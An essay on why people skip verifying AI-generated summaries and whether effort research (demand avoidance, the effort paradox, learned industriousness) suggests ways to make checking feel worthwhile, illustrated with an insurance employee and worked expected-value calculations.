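# Can people learn to find checking AI rewarding? The effort paradox and learned industriousness

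## Why checking AI is a decision about effort

Scrutiny of AI output means checking it independently before accepting it, for instance by opening the source the AI summarised or by working the problem oneself. An employee at an insurance company might ask an AI system to summarise an engineer's 40-page report on a damaged building and get half a page that reads well. She can forward the summary as it stands, or first spend perhaps twenty minutes comparing it closely with the report. AI summaries sometimes contain errors, and a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph looks no different from a right one. Forwarding a summary that contains an error would be overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong.

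She has the report, can read it, and knows that the system makes mistakes, so whether she checks depends on whether the work seems worth doing. Psychologists have studied choices of that kind since at least the 1920s. Most of their research treats effort as something people try to minimize. Other work suggests that people sometimes value effort, and according to a theory called learned industriousness, effort becomes less unpleasant, or even rewarding, for people who have repeatedly been rewarded for working hard. If the theory is right, an AI tool might be able to make its users want to check its work. However, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which nobody used an AI system, so whether it applies to checking AI needs examining at each step.

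### Effort, demand and distrust

Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, define effort as the intensification of mental or physical activity in the service of a goal, and distinguish it from demand, which is a property of the task. A 40-page report is more demanding to check than a two-page one, whoever does the checking. Effort is what the employee puts in, and she may read every page, skim the headings or leave the file closed. The distinction explains how someone who can do algebra can still get a simple algebra problem wrong.

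People usually put more effort into harder tasks, but not when the incentive is too small or the demand too high. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) describe an experiment with four levels of difficulty. Effort, measured by the response of the heart and blood vessels, rose over the first three levels and fell at the fourth, which was impossible. The experiment used a laboratory task, but if the result extends to checking AI, the output that is hardest to verify could receive the least scrutiny.

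Scrutiny also differs from distrust. Distrust is roughly the belief that the system is often wrong, while scrutiny means checking a particular piece of output. A user can thoroughly distrust an AI system and never check it, either because she ignores its output or because she uses it anyway and hopes for the best. Another user may think the system very reliable and still open the source whenever a figure matters. Making people more suspicious of AI in general is therefore different from getting them to check it, and it does harm if they start to reject correct output.

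### The evidence that people avoid mental effort

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an animal choosing between two equally rewarding actions gradually learns to take the one that requires less work. Researchers long assumed that the same holds for thinking. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) found no direct test of this assumption, so they devised one, the demand selection task.

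In their first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured digit. If the digit was blue, participants said whether it was less than five; if it was purple, they said whether it was even. In one deck, the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so participants could usually keep applying the same rule. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time, so they had to keep switching. The experimenters did not tell them about this difference. Participants chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference, and 36 of the 43 chose it more than half the time.

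Kool and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for choosing the easy deck. Participants believed that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they had no reason to hurry. Fourteen participants had a higher error rate on the easy deck but chose it even more often, on 80% of trials, which is hard to explain as a wish to avoid mistakes. Twelve said they had noticed no difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and they chose the easy one on 71% of trials.

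The fourth experiment comes closest to checking. Sixteen participants saw completed two-digit subtractions and judged whether the answer shown was right; half of the answers were off by one or two. One option led to problems that involved carrying a digit and the other to problems that did not, and participants chose the easier option 73% of the time. But they never had the option of accepting an answer unchecked. Errors were also far more common than a user would expect from a good AI system, and the computer told participants after each judgement whether they had got it right.

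Later studies have also found that people tend to choose the less demanding option. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people doing a task like the card experiment chose the low-demand option 65% of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, participants chose between an easier option that gave them a colour cue and a harder one that required them to judge quantities. They chose the easier one 87% of the time. Da Silva Castanheira et al. (2026) extended the finding to choices between gambles, which resemble everyday judgement more than sorting digits does.

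Still, a preference of 65% or 68% is modest. Participants chose the harder deck about a third of the time, and Kool and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted variety or have understood the instructions as a request to use both decks. The preference can disappear when two options differ only slightly in the effort they require. Participants in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* were fairly indifferent between two such levels, and some preferred the harder one. The employee's options differ much more, since forwarding the summary takes a second and checking it takes twenty minutes. She can also see the difference in advance, and *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* mentions some evidence that people who notice which option is harder avoid it more. She may therefore be more inclined to skip the check than participants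 were to choose the easy deck. However, an error in an insurance claim matters more than a wrong answer about a coloured digit, which could make her more willing to check.

Lack of ability does not explain the avoidance. In the sample of 811 people, those with higher IQ scores avoided demand slightly more than others did (a correlation of 0.21). One of Kool and colleagues' experiments did find that people who slowed down most when switching rules avoided switching more, but it had only 19 participants. Clever users may be just as likely as others to skip checking an AI's work.

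All these studies record choices, which don't show how the effort felt. To examine that, David and colleagues collected 170 studies from 2019 and 2020 in which 4,670 people performed 358 tasks, including categorising sounds, flying a simulator and operating on patients. Everyone then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how taxing a task was. Its items include effort, meaning how hard the person had to work, and frustration, meaning how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the person felt. On scales converted to a common range of about 100 points, average frustration was 0.85 points higher for each extra point of average effort (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

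That 0.85 is the slope of a line through group averages, not a correlation coefficient. It does not establish that a given person feels worse whenever she works harder, though David and colleagues point to earlier studies that do find this. Average frustration was also mild, at 34.6. The result is impressive because it varied so little. David and colleagues tested 15 characteristics of the people and the tasks, including education, work experience, feedback, control over the work and real consequences for others, and found only one significant difference, a somewhat weaker link in studies from Asia. They conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive.

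Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, consider this conclusion premature. They argue that the effort item measures how difficult the task was, not how intensely people thought, which would make the finding one about demand. This objection has some force, because the item asks how hard one "had to work". They also doubt that the tasks included thinking that people had started of their own accord, where theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with less bad feeling. David and colleagues can reply that greater freedom within a task did not weaken the link between effort and bad feeling, but people given freedom within an assigned task still haven't chosen the task. The meta-analysis seems to be good evidence that demanding tasks frustrate people when somebody else sets them, but it leaves open whether all hard thinking is unpleasant.

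Only 11 of the 358 tasks paid people according to their performance, another gap that matters for any plan to reward checking. Most participants received the same pay however hard the task was, and David and colleagues say they cannot rule out that feeling underpaid caused some of the participants' frustration.

None of these studies measured how it feels to check an AI system's work. Erik Bijleveld, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, says in a Radboud University article that generative AI can save people a lot of annoying brainwork but that the results will also feel less rewarding. This is his expectation, which the meta-analysis did not test. If he is right about the brainwork, a user who checks the output has to do some of the work she turned to the tool to avoid.

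### The expected value of a check

If people weigh effort against reward, they should accept effort when they get enough in return. Kool and colleagues tested this with a game in which participants filled or cleared a grid. Sometimes the grid changed abruptly in mid-game so that the opposite goal became quicker to reach, but switching to it meant reversing the rule for which key to press. Unpaid participants stayed with the slower goal after 43% of these changes, but chose the slower goal only 34% of the time at the start of a game. Participants paid 1 or 10 cents per completed game stayed with the slower goal 32% of the time and chose it at the start 30% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. A small payment for results was enough to offset the avoidance, and paying 10 cents instead of 1 had no detectable effect.

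The expected value of control is a theory that turns this trade into a calculation. "Control" refers to the deliberate steering of one's attention and thought towards a goal. According to the theory, a person weighs up the possible amounts of mental effort and chooses the one whose expected payoff exceeds its cost by the most. In the notation of Inzlicht and colleagues, slightly simplified:

EV(effort) = Σᵢ [Pr(outcomeᵢ | effort) × Value(outcomeᵢ)] − Cost(effort)

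Pr(outcomeᵢ | effort) is the probability of a particular outcome given that amount of effort, and Value(outcomeᵢ) is what the outcome is worth to the person. The formula multiplies the two for each outcome, adds the products, and subtracts the cost of the effort. The effort has this cost whether or not it succeeds.

Suppose that the AI system's summaries are wrong 5% of the time and that a check catches 80% of the errors. A caught error is worth 10 to the employee, in whatever units she uses, and a check costs her 0.6 in the same units. Let forwarding the summary unread count as zero. A check then catches an error with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and in all other cases it gains her nothing, so

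EV(check) = 0.04 × 10 − 0.6 = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2

Skipping the check is the better choice for her, so she skips it, even if she is careful and knows the system makes mistakes. She will accept about five wrong summaries in every hundred, and each decision to skip the check will have been reasonable by her own standards.

The numbers are invented, but they show what would change her mind. She would check if the effort fell below 0.4, if she thought the error rate was above 7.5%, or if a caught error were worth more than 15 to her. In this formula, distrust is a higher estimate of the error rate. Making the check more thorough would not be enough by itself, because even a check that caught every error would be worth only 0.5 to her, less than the 0.6 of effort. The result also depends on whose values go into the formula. If a caught error is worth 50 to the insurance company, each check yields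 the company 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, even after it compensates her for the effort. The company misses out on that gain each time she decides, sensibly for her, not to check.

The cost term is the least secure part of the theory. Otto et al. (2026) write that cognitive neuroscience has several theories of where the cost of mental effort comes from, but no consensus. It is also doubtful that people redo the calculation each time. Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, told participants before a task how difficult it would be and how much a correct answer would earn. When this information applied only to the next trial, participants made no evident use of it. When it applied to the next six, the prospect of a higher reward improved their performance. Kukkonen and colleagues conclude that adjusting one's effort is itself costly. Their tasks involved moving dots and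 coloured words, which is very different from checking AI, but a user who handles thirty summaries a day may well settle into a general habit of checking or not checking instead of deciding summary by summary.

### Three meanings of "rewarding"

To say that checking could become rewarding is ambiguous, and the possible meanings call for different evidence.

In the most modest case, the user comes to mind checking less, so the cost in the formula shrinks but stays above zero. Researchers can test for this by asking users to rate their discomfort during equally difficult checks before and after some training, or by finding the smallest payment for which they will do a check. It is better to ask about discomfort than effort. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants rated both throughout a memory task, and only their discomfort predicted whether they would be willing to repeat it. An employer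 may not notice any change when users mind checking less. If the employee's cost drops from 0.6 to 0.5 but must fall below 0.4 before she checks, she will find checking easier to bear and still skip it.

"Rewarding" could also mean that users choose to check without a reward. In a behavioural test of this, a tool would give points or money for checking for a while and then stop. Skipping a check would be easy and carry no penalty, and the researcher would count how often users still opened the source, compared with similar users who never received the rewards. The error rate and the stakes have to be the same for both groups. Otherwise the trained users may check more because they have learned that the system is often wrong, which would be useful but wouldn't change how they value the effort. Even a clear result would not show how they feel about checking. David and colleagues suggest that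 people play chess despite the mental effort, not because of it, since winning and feeling competent outweigh the unpleasantness. A user might likewise check every summary for the sake of accuracy and still dislike doing it.

Finally, the user might enjoy checking. Pleasure at finding an error is poor evidence of this, because it may be pleasure in the result. A better test is to ask users how they feel while they are comparing the summary with the source and don't yet know whether it is right, and to include many checks that turn up no errors. In the formula, the effort term would then count in favor of checking instead of against it. Such a user would have some reason to check even a summary she knew to be correct, so enjoyment goes beyond what a tool needs to reduce overreliance and could waste her time.

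Compulsion can produce a lot of checking without any of this. Some interfaces use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept AI advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. If the insurance company's software refuses to forward a summary until the employee has opened the report, its log will record that she opens every report. Her cost may still be 0.6, and the company could find out by removing the requirement and seeing whether she keeps opening the reports. She also still decides how closely to read, which the log doesn't record. Compulsion may even make the effort feel worse. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* found that effort people felt a task required of them was associated with negative feelings, while effort they felt they were giving freely was associated with positive ones. Those are associations between ratings,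 so they don't show whether giving users a choice would make the same check more pleasant.

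## The effort paradox: valuing the result or valuing the effort

In the employee's calculation, effort is only a cost. Most models of effort in psychology and economics treat it that way, including earlier ones by Inzlicht and colleagues, who now argue that this view is incomplete. People run marathons and solve sudokus in their free time, and they often value something they worked for more than an identical thing they got without work. Inzlicht and colleagues call this the effort paradox: people tend to avoid effort, yet effort can make its result more valuable, and people sometimes choose an activity because it is hard.

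The claim covers two kinds of value, which have different consequences for checking. Product value is the extra value that effort gives to its result. For example, the employee may be more pleased to find a wrong figure after twenty minutes of comparing than she would be if the software had flagged it. Effort value is value attached to exerting effort itself, whatever the result, so the twenty minutes would be worth something to her even if every figure turned out to be right. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that more research supports product value than effort value, and that future experiments still need to separate the two.

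### Both kinds of value in the formula

To represent effort value, Inzlicht and colleagues give effort a reward as well as a cost. In slightly simplified notation:

EV(effort) = Σᵢ [Pr(outcomeᵢ | effort) × Value(outcomeᵢ)] + Reward(effort) − Cost(effort)

The reward, like the cost, comes before the outcome and does not depend on it. To represent product value, they replace the value of each outcome with a larger one:

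Value(outcomeᵢ) + w × effort × Value(outcomeᵢ)

Here w is the weight a particular person gives to effort. If w × effort is 0.5, a good result is worth 50% more to her than it would be without the effort.

The employee's check was worth −0.2, because it had a 4% chance of catching an error worth 10 to her and cost her 0.6 in effort. If the effort itself is worth 0.3 to her, the check becomes worth doing:

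0.04 × 10 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.1

If she instead gets a 50% bonus on the result, a caught error is worth 15 and she is merely indifferent:

0.04 × 15 − 0.6 = 0

The product bonus would have to be 75% to bring her to 0.1. It has so little effect because she gets it only when she catches an error, which happens in 4 checks out of 100. Each of the other 96 leaves her 0.6 worse off and brings no bonus. If she checks thirty summaries a day, she will catch nothing on about 29% of days. She gets effort value on every check, whether or not she catches an error.

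The difference grows as the AI system improves. The table shows what a check is worth to her at three error rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Summaries that are wrong | No added value | Effort value of 0.3 | 50% bonus on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5% | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1% | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.48 |

When 10% of summaries are wrong, the product bonus adds more than effort value, but she would check without either. When 1% are wrong, the bonus adds only 0.04. Effort value still adds 0.3, but it can also motivate checks that aren't worth doing. If a caught error is worth 50 to the insurance company, the net value of a check at that error rate is 0.008 × 50 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the company should want her to skip it too. An employee with an effort value of 0.6 would still check.

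Product value can also work against checking, because effort intensifies how people feel about bad outcomes as well as good ones. Inzlicht and colleagues note that losing is more bitter the harder one has tried. An employee may feel worse about an error missed after twenty minutes of comparison than about one missed after a glance.

### Evidence that effort adds value to its result

The best-known explanation of product value is effort justification, which comes from cognitive dissonance theory. In this theory, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict, as "I worked hard for this" does with "this isn't much good". They can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the thing is good after all. In the classic experiment, published by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills in 1959, women who had to read embarrassing sexual material aloud to join a discussion group rated a dull discussion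 by the group more favourably than women who got in more easily. Inzlicht and colleagues say such research has repeatedly found that people like things more after working for them. But reading something embarrassing is unpleasant without being especially effortful, so the 1959 experiment is weak evidence about twenty minutes of careful comparison.

Rats also value food that follows hard work more than identical food that follows easy work, and researchers have found comparable results in pigeons, starlings and locusts. Locusts presumably do not justify their past decisions to themselves, so researchers who study animals favour a contrast explanation, in which effort puts the animal into a bad state and the food seems better by comparison. If contrast also explains product value in people, that value depends on the effort being unpleasant. Making checks less unpleasant could then make catching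 an error less satisfying, and a designer would have to compromise between the two goals of less unpleasant checks and satisfying catches.

The IKEA effect is closer to ordinary work. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named it in 2012 after the furniture that customers assemble at home. As Inzlicht and colleagues describe it, people will pay more for objects they built themselves than for the same objects built by experts. Effort may not be the whole explanation, since people who build a box also handle it for longer and may be proud of their skill. The definition also covers only objects that people assemble successfully, which limits how far it applies to checking. An employee who corrects a wrong figure in an AI system's summary has made a better summary, but if she finds nothing wrong, the summary stays as the AI system wrote it. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI*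 (2025) applies the IKEA effect to students who use AI and asks whether tools could reward them for making more effort, but this is a proposal that the paper does not test.

Who benefits may also matter. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* compared effort that earned a reward for the participant with effort that earned one for somebody else. Effort increased the value of the reward afterwards when participants worked for themselves, but reduced it before, during and after the work when another person received the money. The company gains most from an error the employee catches, so she might get little product value from her checks unless she also has a stake in the result, such as her own reputation.

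### When the added value arrives

The employee decides whether to check before she has done any work, but most of the evidence for product value is about how people feel afterwards. The 50% bonus in the calculation above affects her decision only if she foresees it. If she doesn't, she still values the check at −0.2 when she decides.

An experiment with stairs suggests that this is a real problem. In *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) asked participants to choose between money and an item that came with varying amounts of stair climbing. The climb was either still to come or already done. Some participants had experienced the real climb and had the item in front of them, while others imagined both. With real stairs, more climbing made the item less valuable to participants beforehand and more valuable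 afterwards.

Individuals differed a good deal, which Marcowski and colleagues describe with a single equation:

sv(x) = x × [1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂]

The subjective value sv(x) is what an item of ordinary value x is worth to someone when it requires effort E. The term with δ₁ adds value and the term with δ₂ subtracts it. The two δs set how strongly effort acts in each direction, the two γs set how its influence changes as effort grows, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. When ω is close to 1 and γ₁ equals 1, the equation reduces to roughly the product bonus of Inzlicht and colleagues. With other settings, value falls as effort rises, or a little effort makes an item more attractive and a lot makes it less attractive. Marcowski and colleagues found people of all these types. The equation fitted their choices better than earlier ones did, but with five adjustable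 numbers it can fit many different curves, and the analysis was not preregistered. Climbing stairs is also very different from reading a report. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a user who finds one check satisfying will come back to do another.

Effort value does not have this problem, because it arises during the effort or in anticipation of it. Inzlicht and colleagues give the example of flow, in which someone is so absorbed in a challenging activity that she enjoys doing it. Learned industriousness would be another example if the theory is right.

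People also sometimes value effort in advance. They give more to a cancer charity when fundraising involves a five-mile run than when it involves a picnic, which researchers call the martyrdom effect. Adding more miles seems to make little difference, and Inzlicht and colleagues speculate that the step from no effort to some may be what matters. If so, a short check might give a user as much of this value as a long one. But they say there is much less research on value before or during effort than on value afterwards.

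### Effort against doing nothing

One way to test whether people value effort is to let them choose between thinking and doing nothing. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht (2023), in *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, did this in 12 studies with 1,225 participants. In the first two, participants could either add three to each of four digits, so that 1729 became 4052, or look at a blank screen with the words "do nothing". Each trial was programmed to last ten seconds either way, so doing nothing saved no time. Participants chose the arithmetic 60% of the time in one study and 58% in the other. When the task was only to add one to each digit, participants were indifferent in two studies and slightly preferred doing nothing in a third, choosing the arithmetic 46% of the time.

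Two further studies tested a choice a little closer to using AI. Participants could either name the ink colours of printed colour words (the word "red" in green letters, for example) or watch a recording of a computer doing it. They chose to do the task themselves 63% of the time in one study and 67% in the other. People seem to prefer doing a simple mental task to watching a machine do it, at least for ten seconds at a time.

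However, the preference for effort was small when pooled over all 12 studies (d = 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.41), and it disappeared under looser rules about whose data to include. Wu and colleagues left out 780 people who admitted doing something else during the session, such as looking at their phones. That was sensible for an experiment on idleness, but office workers have phones and other work to do, so the result may not apply to them. Preferences also shifted over time. In a laboratory study with 39 participants and 100 trials, people chose the colour task half the time over the first 25 trials but only 40% of the time overall. They might shift further in someone who checks summaries all year, since that involves far more than 100 repetitions.

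Participants also rated the effortful option as more demanding and less boring, so they may have chosen it to escape boredom rather than because they valued effort. Wu and colleagues conclude that boredom and effort are separate costs that both affect people's choices. The employee can escape boredom without checking the summary, because once she forwards it she can start her next task or go home. A study relevant to her would have to offer participants a better alternative to effort than a blank screen.

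### Meaning without enjoyment

People may value effort because it feels meaningful, even if they do not enjoy it. In the studies by Wu and colleagues, participants generally rated the effortful task as more meaningful than idleness, and equally or more frustrating. *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life* (Campbell, Depow and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,569 people and concludes that effort can add meaning to free time as well.

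Aidan Campbell, who led the leisure studies, says in a Rotman School of Management article that people find an activity more meaningful when they are made to work harder at it, whatever their personality. He adds that people seem to dislike guaranteed failure, though he calls this result only suggestive. Personality still affects how much meaning people find in effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, a preprint with five studies and 3,323 participants, describes a stable tendency to find effort meaningful. This tendency is closely related to industriousness and distinct from need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

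Meaning could therefore lead someone to check without reward or pleasure, but its influence on choice looks weak. In the studies by Wu and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of how meaningful they find effort chose the effortful task only slightly more often (a correlation of 0.08). The correlation with need for cognition was a little higher, at 0.16. People also choose their own leisure activities, but the insurance company decides which reports need summarising, so someone who finds meaning in learning the violin may find none in comparing repair costs.

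### Could effort make users less critical?

A tool that uses product value risks making people less critical of an AI answer they have worked hard on, if they become fonder of it as a result. Suppose the employee spends twenty minutes rewording her instructions, asking for new versions and moving paragraphs around. The summary is now partly her own work, and a serious mistake in it would mean that some of that work was wasted. Effort justification predicts that she will rate the summary more highly than an outsider would. We can infer from this theory that she would also overlook more errors, but the nearest studies measured how much people felt a text was theirs, not how critically they read it.

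*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) compared people who wrote without AI with people who gave an AI system prompts of 3, 50 or 150 words. Average ownership ratings rose with prompt length, from 1.8 to 3.9 to 4.6, and were 6.3 for writing without AI. People who reported more effort also felt more ownership (a correlation of 0.66). *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) also found moderate correlations between effort and ownership in two further experiments. Longer prompts also give a writer more say over the content, so effort may not have caused the feeling of ownership.

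These participants were composing, whereas a user who checks is mostly reading. In *Not Just Novelty* (2024), a study of people who used an AI writing tool over time, one user attributed a growing sense of ownership partly to reading and selecting the output more carefully. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), however, participants prepared a case for 15 minutes, either from the file alone or with one of several kinds of AI support. Those who began with a complete AI analysis gave the highest effort ratings, apparently because they had more to read, yet they felt less ownership than those who worked without AI. Reading AI output may create less attachment than shaping it does. That would make checking safer, but checking would then produce little product value to motivate people.

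A tool that made effort valuable could lose its benefit if users became less critical. With an effort value of 0.3, the employee's check was worth 0.1. If fondness for the summary makes her catch 60% of errors instead of 80%, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. She would still log a high rate of checking, but more errors would get through. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in AI answers and randomly assigning some users to spend twenty minutes improving an answer's style. They could then compare how many errors these users catch with how many other people catch when they see the same answer fresh. Until someone runs this test, it seems prudent to have important summaries checked by a person who did not help produce them.

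### When effort adds no value

Inzlicht and colleagues name several conditions under which effort stops adding value, and checking AI output often meets them. People will work only up to a limit, and they value a goal less if it demands more than that. A 40-page engineering report may exceed the limit for someone with twelve other claims to handle. Unrewarded effort can be especially disappointing, and in the example 96 checks in 100 catch nothing. Incentives can also interfere. In many of the classic studies, people who were paid enough for an effortful task did not come to value it more, because they could attribute their effort to the payment. Paying for each check might therefore reduce the value that effort adds to the result.

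The hardest condition to avoid in an AI tool is an obvious, effortless alternative. People give more to a charity when the fundraising takes effort and they consider it by itself. When there is an obvious, easy way to raise money for the same cause, they become less likely to take part in the effortful event. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that effort then feels meaningless. The employee always has an easy alternative because the button that forwards the summary is on the same screen.

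How far the comparison holds depends on her aim. If she only wants to send a summary, forwarding it unread works as well as checking it first. But if she wants to send a correct summary, forwarding it unread works only when the AI system has made no mistake, so the effort of checking serves a purpose that the easy option cannot. Still, when the AI system produces a fluent half-page that is right 95% of the time, it is easy to settle for just sending a summary.

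### The view that people avoid only wasted effort

Some psychologists deny that the paradox exists. Inzlicht himself considers this possibility in *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025), which offers three resolutions. Two of them would make the paradox disappear. People might enjoy the outcome and wrongly attribute the pleasure to the effort, or they might seek effort only for the rewards it brings, as the law of least work allows. In the third, the paradox is real and useful, because being both drawn to effort and put off by it keeps people from doing too little or too much.

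*Do people really avoid effort?* (André et al., 2026) goes further and rejects the idea that effort is inherently unpleasant. In *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, a Neuroscience News article summarising the case, Nathalie André compares effort to money, which people willingly spend on things they want but dislike wasting. On this view, people avoid effort that leads nowhere or brings too little in return, and choosing to run a marathon is no more puzzling than paying for an expensive holiday.

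André argues partly from child development. She expects that if effort were inherently unpleasant, children would avoid it from an early age, but infants show no spontaneous aversion to it. Ten-month-olds who have watched an adult persevere at a difficult task try harder at a problem of their own, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at a difficult task than at an easy one. These findings support her argument less than they appear to. The infants had just seen an adult persist, so they may have learned that trying was worthwhile, which they could learn even if they disliked effort. The six-year-olds smiled after they had succeeded, so they may have been enjoying the result (product value) or simply feeling proud.

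She also argues that people prefer the easier option only when the rewards are strictly equal. This goes too far, since Inzlicht and colleagues cite studies in which people accept smaller rewards to avoid effort. The comparison of effort with money could still hold, because people also refuse to buy things that cost more than they are worth. The card experiments of Kool and colleagues also do not show whether people dislike effort itself or only dislike wasting it, because the harder deck brought no extra reward and participants would have avoided it in either case.

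Better evidence comes from cases where the two views make different predictions. If people avoid all wasted effort, they should not work when they gain nothing from it. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers when it earned them no extra money. They seem to have valued the effort itself, but participants said afterwards that they had found the task interesting, had not wanted to sit idle or had wanted to stay in practice. These are all benefits, so defenders of the wasted-effort view can say that the effort was not wasted. But they can say this about almost any effort people choose, and the more freely they do so, the less the view predicts.

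Some people who seem to love effort may just find hard tasks less demanding than others do. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* tested whether this explains why people choose a harder task. Most participants strongly preferred the easy task. A minority sometimes chose the hard one, especially for a larger reward, and how much the hard task slowed them down helped predict this choice. An experienced claims handler who checks every summary may likewise just be quick at it.

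If effort is unpleasant only when people think it wasted, useful work should be less frustrating than pointless work. The meta-analysis by David and colleagues counts against this, because the link between effort and frustration was not detectably weaker in tasks with real consequences for other people. Surgeons, for example, presumably don't think operating on a patient is wasted effort. The result is not decisive, since people can feel that important work is badly rewarded. The wasted-effort view seems to explain people's choices well, but it is doubtful that it explains how effort feels. It still makes effort value less necessary for explaining those choices, because product value, boredom and ordinary rewards can account for many of them.

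The value of checking then depends largely on whether a check that finds nothing counts as wasted. The example has so far assumed that it does. If the employee instead values knowing that she has verified the summary, and this is worth 0.3 to her each time she finds no error, the check is worth 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 0.3 − 0.6, or about 0.09. That is nearly the same as with an effort value of 0.3, but she only has to value a verified summary, not the effort itself. However, she will miss an error in one check out of every hundred, and she will value that summary just as much as the error-free ones.

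## How rewarded effort could become rewarding

The calculations so far have treated the value that the employee puts on effort as fixed. Learned industriousness is a theory of how that value changes with experience. In *Learned Industriousness*, Eisenberger (1992) argues that some people work harder than others of equal ability and motivation partly because their hard work was usually rewarded in the past. Those rewards should have made effort less unpleasant to them, even in tasks that never earned a reward.

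### From a reward to a feeling

The theory builds on secondary reinforcers, which become rewarding because they have repeatedly come before a reward. A dog that always hears a click just before it gets food will eventually work to hear the click. Eisenberger proposes that the feeling of working hard can also become a secondary reinforcer. When food, money, praise or success regularly follows hard work, the feeling comes to predict the reward and becomes somewhat rewarding itself, which offsets part of its unpleasantness. Because hard work feels much the same in different tasks, the change carries over from one task to another.

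Without this carry-over, or transfer, the theory would describe little more than habit. Suppose the insurance company praised the employee for checking summaries and she then checked more of them. She might only have got used to opening reports. If she also began to proofread her own letters more carefully, the change would be more general than that habit.

Eisenberger counts many things as effort, including the number of actions a reward requires, their force, speed and precision, and the difficulty of a mental problem. He assumes that these kinds of effort feel similar but not identical, so training should transfer best to tasks that demand the same kind. He concedes that the likeness between mental and physical effort may be partly a metaphor. Rewarding low effort also makes it more attractive and removes some of the value that high effort had acquired.

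Eisenberger says that even after training, an animal or person will still choose the easier of two tasks that bring the same reward. Effort remains unpleasant on balance, but less so. In the formula, Reward(effort) grows but stays smaller than Cost(effort). That increase can still change the employee's decision, since an effort value of 0.3 made her check worthwhile even though Cost(effort) was 0.6. But she would still skip a check if she thought it could bring her nothing else. The theory predicts only that she will mind checking less, which is the most modest of the three meanings of "rewarding".

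### How the value could grow and fade

Eisenberger describes the learning in words. The following rule is an illustration of it and not his model:

V becomes V + 0.1 × (r − V)

V is the value that effort has acquired, and r is 1 if a reward follows the effort and 0 if none does. Each effort moves V a tenth of the way towards r. If V starts at 0, the first rewarded effort raises it to 0.1. The second adds only 0.09, because the reward is now slightly less surprising. After ten rewarded efforts, V is 0.65. If the rewards then stop, each effort lowers V by a tenth of its current value, a decline psychologists call extinction. After ten unrewarded efforts, V is down to 0.23.

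Suppose that effort would be worth 0.4 to the employee if V reached 1. After ten rewarded checks, effort is worth 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 to her, and the next check is worth 0.4 + 0.26 − 0.6 = 0.06, so she does it. But she checks only when V is above 0.5, and three unrewarded checks lower it to 0.47. She then stops checking, so V cannot recover.

The rule also suggests that ordinary checking would teach her very little. If the only reward is catching an error, and 4 checks in 100 catch one, V will stay near 0.04. Users of an accurate AI system therefore have few chances to learn that checking it is rewarding.

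In experiments, animals usually keep going longer after intermittent reward than after constant reward, which Eisenberger calls one of the best-documented effects in research on animal learning. The rule clearly gets this wrong. Suppose that one rat is rewarded for every second effort over 20 efforts and another for each of ten efforts, so that both get ten rewards. Under the rule, V after training is 0.46 for the first rat and 0.65 for the second. After ten further efforts without reward, it falls to 0.16 and 0.23. The rat that was rewarded intermittently should therefore be less persistent.

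The usual explanations depend on details of an animal's history that a single number cannot capture. An animal on intermittent reward has often failed, carried on and then succeeded, so its frustration, or its memory of the last failure, becomes a signal to continue. An animal that has always succeeded has not learned this. The end of the rewards is also harder to notice when gaps between them are normal. Eisenberger accepts that these processes matter and adds another. An animal that must act many times for one reward has worked harder by the time the reward arrives, so it learns to associate reward with greater effort.

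If the same holds for checking, a tool that rewarded some checks unpredictably might have a more lasting effect than one that rewarded them all. But the evidence comes mostly from rats running along alleys and pressing levers. Users can be told that a points scheme has ended, so the effect may not carry over to them.

### Experiments with rats

To test for transfer, researchers reward an animal for hard or easy work at one task and then watch it at another. In a 1967 experiment, one group of rats got food for every trip down a runway and another group for every 15 trips. Both groups then learned to press a lever, with food for each press. When the food stopped, the rats that had made 15 trips for each reward kept pressing longer than the others. Another team later found the same transfer in the opposite direction, from lever pressing to running.

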